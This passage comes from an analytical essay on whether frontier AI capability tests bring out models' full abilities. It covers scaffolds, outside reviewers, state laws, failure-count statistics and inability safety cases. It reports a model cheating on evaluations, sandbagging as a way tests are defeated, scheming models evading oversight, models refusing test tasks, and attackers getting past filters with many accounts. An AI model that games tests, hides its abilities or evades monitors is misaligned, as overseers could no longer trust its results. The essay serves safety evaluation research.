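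In two of the tests, a stronger setup existed than the one OpenAI used. The full version of PostTrainBench allows ten hours, twice as long as the Lite version. For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI first produced a set of strong solutions with a scaffold that spends extra computation, then compared solutions made without that scaffold against them. OpenAI's framework describes testing with the best available scaffolds, but OpenAI does not report what GPT-5.6 scored with the stronger scaffold. There may be good reasons for using the weaker setups, such as cost or a wish to compare models on equal terms.

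Readers also need to know what score would have counted as High. OpenAI gives such figures for biology. In one test, the model must pick out which of five proteins binds to a target, and the indicative threshold is 30%. The text on self-improvement has no equivalent figures, so readers can't work out how far below High the models were, or whether ten hours instead of five might have closed the gap.

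The general statement on elicitation adds little. In the o3 card, OpenAI said it had tried "custom post-training", scaffolding and prompting where relevant. The GPT-5.6 card has almost the same sentence but omits custom post-training, and it gives the same warning that the results are a lower bound. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission. Its practice may not have changed, since it gave at least one outside tester a "railfree" version of Sol.

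OpenAI retired OPQA, an older self-improvement test, partly because a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Any model tested on OPQA before then lost marks on those problems regardless of its ability, and readers could not have detected this from the final scores alone.

OpenAI reports self-improvement tests by only one outside organisation, METR. In its summary, OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's cheating made the model's time horizon unreliable and links to METR's full report, but leaves out METR's conflicting estimates. METR relied on other test results and OpenAI's incident reports, rather than the time horizon, to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement does not confirm that Sol was below High, because a model could fall short of full automation and still be as useful as a mid-career engineer.

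The outside evidence on cybersecurity was better. Irregular ran Sol in its own scaffold on 197 challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, and some of the flaws it found affected widely used systems. In OpenAI's own longest hacking test, which ran for days, Sol found credible leads but did not produce a complete attack. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Irregular's results show how Sol performed on a second set of tasks in a second scaffold. Readers have no similar outside results for self-improvement.

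### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged it below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses this threshold if it can replace the expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to get from a small number of world-leading specialists.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on difficult research tasks. One task concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants on the bacteriophage task, and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth task, said it would have been impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 for Claude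 Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic adds that the teams had "significant operational issues", which it attributes to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capabilities. A weapons programme with millions of dollars could replace a faulty tool or write its own software, so the feasibility scores may understate what such a team could achieve. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic does not name the tools, estimate how much the problems lowered the scores, or report a second run with them fixed.

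Some of the model's weaknesses look harder to fix with better tools. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. A scaffold in which a second model criticises each plan might catch some of these errors, but finding out would require a new test.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise will give warning before someone finds a way around the model's weaknesses.

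In June 2026 Anthropic called its judgement on this threshold much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the judgements on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 may use different definitions.

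Outsiders would find the exercise hard to repeat because they would have to get access to Mythos and recruit experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, is the same model with strong biology safeguards, and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on the previous version, raises a related concern about relying on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

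### Reporting standards and critics

A common reporting format would make omissions easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM specifies what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and comes with a three-page template.

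STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a company could follow it even if it had tested a model in a poor scaffold, though readers would at least be able to see what the company had done. STREAM fits the biology question sets in the o3 card, but it was not designed for hacking tests, self-improvement tests or exercises with teams of experts, which are the evidence behind the three claims.

Full reporting also can't make up for testing the wrong version of a model. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies underestimate risks because they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the writer found limited public evidence that it had followed through.

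One reader replied that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because other people will later fine-tune it and build better scaffolds. The writer largely agreed, but said that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those. The same standard is fair for scaffolds. A developer cannot test with scaffolds that do not exist yet, but it can report results with the best one it already has, which OpenAI did not do for MLE-Bench Revised.

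### What transcripts reveal

To find out whether the setup worked, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. Even a complete description of the setup would not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and dated from February 2024 to May 2025.

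Each model ran in a ReAct loop with a command line, Python, two programs for analysing compiled software and a tool for submitting answers. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right answer, reached the maximum length of text it could process or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

On paper all nine models had the same tools. In practice some barely used them.

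| What AISI found | Where it showed up |
|---|---|
| Model B4 refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. | Very long transcripts, in which 95% of the model's messages were refusals |
| B1, B2 and B3 often wrote messages without calling any tool. | Fewer than 75% of their messages contained a tool call |
| B5 ran into its developer's usage policy. | A policy warning in 31% of its transcripts |
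| A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode. | Counts of reasoning tokens |

B4 sent many of its refusals through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

Suppose a model refuses in 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 14% of them overall. If the refusals are spread evenly across the tasks, the model succeeds in 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. With a threshold of 20%, the refusals alone would put it below the threshold.

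AISI set reasoning to "high" for every model that offered it, but A3 and A4 still barely reasoned. A system card that listed this setting would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the test.

Other models gave up. A1 wrote long, emotional messages of resignation, including one that said it had no access to the program files it needed. Testers can check such a claim. The score is the same whether the files were missing, which would be the testers' fault, or the model overlooked them.

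When a model stopped calling tools, the scaffold sent it an automatic reminder to continue. These reminders used up tokens and cluttered the model's context, which may have lowered its performance further. AISI thought that different instructions might have led the models to use their tools more often, but it did not test this. The study therefore shows that some scores were too low, but not by how much. AISI's automated search for signs that a model had given up covered only 20 of the tasks. The newest models, A4 and B5, showed almost none of those signs, so the problem may be smaller with today's models.

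Nobody can read thousands of transcripts this long. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators on how to build automated scanners and check that they work. The paper includes examples that use Inspect Scout, an open-source program from UK AISI and Meridian Labs. METR's guidelines already call for a third party to review transcripts. A scanner would make that much more practical, but the reviewer first has to get the transcripts from the developer.

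### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators usually get less than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days rather than weeks of access. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice.

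| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Large jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to internals, including the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when a release depends on the result | More innovative methods |

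Evaluators should miss fewer dangerous capabilities when they have deeper access. More time also lets them adapt their tests to the model and fix faults. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak secrets or misuse an unprotected model, and that supervising them takes staff time. They think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a dedicated contact person.

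The levels combine access to the model, information and time. Tools, scaffolds and token budgets are not a separate dimension, although they can decide the result of a hacking test. An evaluator could have full access to a model's internals and still run it in a poor scaffold with too few tokens. For checking a developer's elicitation, information is probably more useful than access to internals, especially the developer's best scaffold, a list of the setups it tried and the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders can interpret a company's results better if they know its test methods.

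### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give some outside reviewers much more access. The arrangements differ in what the reviewers can see and how much control the company keeps over what they publish.

| Reviewer | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| External reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | The reviewer may not disclose confidential information |
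| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic chooses external reviewers who know how capability tests can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the choice. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and where they disagree. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

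A good reviewer would probably ask about scaffolds and token budgets when judging the reasoning, but the policy contains no instruction to do so. It also does not guarantee reviewers transcripts or the chance to run their own tests. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions.

The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model Anthropic has judged to be over its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to assess the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular ones. But if a test doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities, Anthropic could wrongly judge the model to be below the threshold, and the review would not be required.

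Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's figure does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company distinguishes from a doubling in researchers' productivity. If Anthropic reversed its decision, a heavily redacted Risk Report on the model would need an external review.

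About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, and because the current policy has no rule on elicitation, the third party has nothing to check on that subject. Anthropic's own staff may be a better safeguard, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously.

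Anthropic announced METR's new access in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared the six METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Because the METR staff have the access of an employee, they are far better placed than readers of a system card to find out which scaffolds Anthropic tried and whether its tools worked, though whether they do so depends on how METR spends its time.

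OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, so OpenAI's elicitation will get an independent check only if one of those scopes includes it. The right to request delays also matters more for capability tests than for most research, because people will already be using the model if a report on poor elicitation comes out after the release.

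METR is on both lists and wrote the most detailed guidelines on elicitation. That makes it well qualified to judge whether a company tested a model properly, but it also means that much of the outside checking at two leading developers depends on one organisation and its view of what good testing requires.

### State laws and the White House accord

All these arrangements are voluntary, but California law requires some of the reporting. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

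SB 53 does not set a standard for elicitation or require an outside audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that fact. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover how it describes a test. If a company reported that it had used the best available scaffold when it knew of a much better one, California's attorney general might have a case. A report that mentioned only "a variety of elicitation methods" would be much harder to challenge, so the law may encourage developers to be vague both in what they promise and in how they describe their tests.

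New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which would have covered tools and scaffolds. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The Act creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. EU regulators can demand more, because companies that follow the Code of Practice have to describe their elicitation to the AI Office.

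The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

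The companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before the standards are due. Internal controls could require someone independent of the testing team to review the scaffold, the token budget and a sample of transcripts before the company reports that a model is below a threshold. If the standards cover only matters such as staffing and lines of responsibility, an auditor could approve a company's controls without examining any tests.

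## Can a failed test with full tools support an inability safety case?

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at GovAI and AISI wrote a template for the full argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it failed hacking tests. They offer the template as a proof of concept and mark where the argument could fail. Tools matter most to the claim that the tests brought out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.

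### From a risk to a test score

The template uses a notation from safety engineering called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The developer also records "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

Goemans and colleagues first separate conventional attacks from novel ones. The capability tests cover only conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The developer would instead watch for novel attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary.

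In an inability safety case, the developer writes risk models that each combine a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of the next actor up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to cover at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

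The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which testers can run and which predict success in the real attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Ideally, testers set the pass mark by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. This measure isn't fully reliable because volunteers in a study have different motives from real attackers. Commercial pressure may also tempt a developer to pick tasks that its model performs badly on.

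In the last step, testers run the model on the tasks, for example by giving people a chat window and measuring how much better they do with it. But a technically skilled attacker could get better results by building an agent with the model than by chatting with it, so Goemans and colleagues want separate automated tests of such agents.

### The claim about elicitation

A low score supports the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if testers brought out the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues divide the claim that testers did so into two parts.

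| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary under-elicitation: the testers were thorough enough | Compliance with guidelines such as METR's, and quality audits; a watch on public leaderboards and developer forums for better methods; fine-tuning on examples of the task | Outsiders may keep their improvements secret; states may have better private data, such as an unpublished collection of software flaws |
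| No sandbagging | Fine-tuning on successful examples, which should draw out abilities that the model hides | The model's abilities may have jumped suddenly, so that it can resist; the examples may suit the model badly or not carry over to new tasks |

An audit can show that testers followed a procedure, but not that the procedure found the best setup. Leaderboards can't show this either, because they rank public scaffolds by how well they work with other models, and the best scaffold often differs between models.

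Fine-tuning appears in both rows, so if it fails, both claims lose support. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it must fail for attacks humans have not yet discovered, because testers can train a model on known software flaws but have no examples of these attacks. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could leave the second row for later because they thought the leading models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a developer who uses the template today can't assume the same of current models.

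The template then needs a third claim, that these two rows cover all the important causes of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues leave it as "an assumption unsupported by evidence". There is reason to doubt it, because they define ordinary under-elicitation as a lack of rigour by the testers, and a score may be too low even when the testers are rigorous and the model isn't sandbagging. For example, a careful tester may cut off the internet to protect real companies, or may be unable to obtain an attacker's specialist software.

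A developer could stretch the definition to include these cases, but audits and fine-tuning would not rule them out. A better option would be to add a separate claim that the test included every tool the attacker could obtain, supported by a list of every tool the testers withheld.

### What zero successes show

Suppose the elicitation claim holds, and the model fails every one of N independent attempts. The 95% upper bound on its success rate per attempt is

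U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For 50 attempts, U is about 5.8%. If the true rate were higher than that, 50 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Doctors use the same calculation for side effects that have not yet occurred in a trial. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by N, gives nearly the same answer, 6%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

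The bound holds only if testers fix N before they see any results and the attempts are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) sets out these conditions for a different use, checking detectors of AI-written text. Even when they are met, the bound doesn't give the probability that the model's success rate has any particular value.

An attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of U, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

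1 − (1 − U)^K = 1 − 0.05^(K/N).

With N = 50 and K = 100, this comes to 99.75%. The true success rate may be zero, but a developer whose only evidence is 50 failures cannot rule out that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

The formula also gives the number of failures testers would need. The table assumes they want 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of even one success is below 5%. It uses AISI's costs of about $10 for a 50-million-token hacking run and $85 for a run on a simulated network.

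| Attacker's tries | Failures needed | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | $590 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 585 | $5,850 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 5,841 | $58,000 | $500,000 |

Testers have to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, regardless of the cost per run. A large developer could afford to spend half a million dollars testing an important claim, but the published tests on simulated networks usually stop at ten attempts.

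Independence is the condition testers are most likely to break. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Testers can therefore learn much less from ten attempts at each of five tasks than from one attempt at each of 50 tasks.

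The same pattern applies to attackers. If a 5.8% success rate means that the model always breaks into about one company in 17 and never into the others, 100 tries at a single company are no better than one. But an attacker who tries 100 different companies has a 99.75% chance of getting into at least one. It is therefore harder to rule out a successful attack by criminals who will rob any company than by a group that wants one particular victim.

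*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that could require fewer runs than counting failures. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the spread of those estimates to predict the worst case among a larger number of new queries. The method requires the new queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers choose queries they think will succeed.

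### How tools change the value of a failure

All these figures apply only to the setup that testers used, and more attempts in a poor setup don't make up for a missing tool. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that shows why. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model has the dangerous ability, and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. After n failures, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

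Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose a model without the ability never completes the task, so q₀ = 0, and a tester initially thinks the model is as likely to have the ability as not. The values of q₁ here are invented. In a chat window, even a model with the ability might succeed in only 0.1% of attempts. Fifty failures then give Λ = 0.95, and the tester should still assign a 49% probability to the model having the ability. With a command line and a large token budget, a model with the ability might succeed in 10% of attempts. Fifty failures then give Λ = 0.005, and the probability falls to about 0.5%.

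Full tools make a failure informative because they raise q₁, but nobody knows q₁ for the model under test. Testers can get a rough idea of it with a positive control, by running the same tasks in the same setup on a model known to have the ability. The Kimi K3 test in effect included one. The leading US models completed about half of the ExploitBench tasks on average, so Kimi K3's zero was not due to tasks that no model could do. The setup may still have suited the US models better.

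Testers of the most capable existing model have no stronger model to use as a control, but they can use people. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions and affordances as its agents. If the experts succeed, the tools are sufficient for the task, though the model may still have trouble with how the scaffold presents them.

AISI wrote in 2024 that people can trust negative evidence only if they have positive reasons to think the search was reliable. Its example was a red team (a group that tries to defeat a safety measure), which has to be capable and have an incentive to succeed.

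### Putting a number on the whole argument

Claims in the template are either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities would be more accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users check that the argument is logically sound, look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and try to resolve them, then decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

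Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the branch on novel attacks, not the claim about elicitation. They expanded the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The argument has seven components, all of which must hold.

Multiplying invented probabilities for the components gave an overall confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 1, gave 0. The developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in this one claim.

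Barrett and colleagues thought that level would be extremely difficult to reach, because several components depend on judgements about events that have not happened. Multiplying the components also treats them as independent, although several may depend on the same team and budget. It also gives a lower result to a developer who splits one vague step into four careful ones, because there are more numbers below 1 to multiply.

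Practitioners are sceptical as well. Other researchers interviewed 19 of them about safety cases, and only one had a positive opinion of numerical methods. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against taking the absolute figures seriously. They recommend using the figures to compare two versions of an argument or to find an argument's weakest part.

The method is helpful for elicitation when used that way. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of three claims: that there was no ordinary under-elicitation, that there was no sandbagging, and that nothing else went wrong. Multiplying these gives 73%, and the cautious method gives 70%. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 98.3% for each claim, including the third, the completeness claim, for which the template has no evidence. Work on that claim would probably raise confidence more than another audit would.

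### An inability case under review

Google DeepMind has published an inability case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

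Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months assessing this case, again using Assurance 2.0. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praise DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure. They found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacks these abilities in actual use.

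One reason was that the reviewers could not tell what system the case covered. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. It also offered no proof that the model had not been sandbagging, and no expiry date for the case.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The harm required access to an important system but no concealment, so a safety case that leaves out a model's permissions may rest on tests of the wrong ability. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard that a deployment decision requires.

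### Can any test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart think tests can't set an upper limit on capability, which would mean that no test can show a model is unable to do something under all circumstances. They expect this to hold as long as testers judge a model only by its behaviour. In their GPT-4 Turbo example, a new scaffold raised the score from 5% to 71%, and allowing several attempts raised it to 100%. A model can also learn from the text in its context during a task, so one that narrowly fails every part of an attack when tested on each separately may still pick up the missing skill and complete the whole attack.

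Kaur reaches the same conclusion from the formula. If an inability claim covers every possible way of eliciting the ability, the model is almost as likely to fail the test when the claim is false as when it is true, however many attempts testers make.

Supporters of inability arguments have four replies, and each works only under certain conditions.

**Conservative thresholds.** Goemans and colleagues would set the threshold low enough that a model scoring below it wouldn't become dangerous even with secret scaffolds and private data. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the score rose from 5% to 71%. If the dangerous level were 50%, a margin covering a rise that large would put the threshold below zero, and no model could pass. That rise began from a weak setup, however. Testers who have already supplied good tools and a large budget need a smaller margin, so a conservative threshold can add to full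 tool access but can't replace it.

The developer can try to measure how far the score might rise, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive without human control. It measured the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, then looked for reasons the figure might be too low.

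| Estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| With cheating counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Level that METR still considered too low for either danger | 20 hours |

METR also tried two other scaffolds, but both seemed to do worse than its own. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, although scores rose only modestly after 5 million. This is close to what an inability case needs, because the developer can see how much each change added to the scores and how much room for improvement is left.

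But METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR also warned that a sudden breakthrough could disrupt the trend behind its projection.

By February 2026, three months after METR had set out the 20-hour level, its tests could no longer show that a leading model was below it. METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60 hours. This result does not refute METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI's models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

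A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that having people complete 50 new 32-hour tasks twice each would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. They expect that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Other evidence is available but less objective. For example, Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

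An inability claim can be limited to a named actor and period. If it covers a small criminal group for six months, testers can at least list the scaffolds and budgets within that group's reach. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can probably outdo amateurs, but doubt that they can match a state, partly because states' capabilities are secret.

If the developer narrows the claim to one class of actors, it needs another argument to cover the rest. Narrowing the claim also understates the number of attempts. One group may make only 100, but 50 such groups make 5,000, and if one of them publishes a working scaffold, the others can use it the next day. The developer therefore has to count the attempts of everyone in the named class and include any tool that a more skilled actor is likely to release.

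**Retesting.** Frequent retests catch improvements that the margin did not allow for, but only after someone has made them. Retesting helps if the developer notices the improvement quickly and is willing to act. Goemans and colleagues warn that this can fail because harm may come faster than monitoring can detect it, or because developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. The seven-day plan that Barrett and colleagues examined shows how tight the timing would have to be. Retesting also requires tasks that the best models still fail, and METR was running out of those in early 2026.

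Barnett and Thiergart are right about the unlimited claim, but a safety case needs only a much weaker one. A model's failure is good evidence that a named group will not succeed with it in the next few months if the model scores far below the threshold in the best of several well-equipped setups, a stronger model succeeds in the same setups, and the developer can withdraw the model within days. The evidence weakens quickly as the score approaches the threshold, and for the leading models in hacking there is no longer any such evidence.

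### After a model crosses the threshold

Inability still matters when a developer has to rely on safeguards, as OpenAI does with Astra in cybersecurity, because the AI Security Institute expects arguments about safeguards to include some inability claims. For example, a developer that relies on filters to stop malicious users also has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

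DeepMind's inability case is partly about human oversight, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for not describing that oversight in practical terms.

Tests of safeguards have the same statistical limits. If a red team fails in all 50 independent attempts to get past a filter, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is again 5.8%.

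Safeguards can make that bound more useful, though, by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose the developer closes an account after three suspicious attempts. At a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, an attacker with one account has about a 16% chance of succeeding, compared with 99.75% for 100 attempts. An attacker who can open 33 accounts is again almost certain to succeed, so the developer must show that new accounts are hard to get. Capping tokens or withholding a tool similarly reduces what testers have to cover, provided that attackers can't get the model elsewhere.

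Inability claims remain important for smaller models and for abilities that a model has not yet reached, such as developing novel weapons or automating research. They could also help companies that build products on someone else's model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own safety cases, but developers do not currently supply one.

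Developers of open-weight models depend the most on the model's inability, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals and run it without filters or monitoring. A failed test is also weakest as evidence for these models, because users can try any number of times and keep improving the scaffold. For example, if GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's simulated network because of poor planning, a better scaffold may get it further, and its developer can't take back the copies that people have already downloaded.
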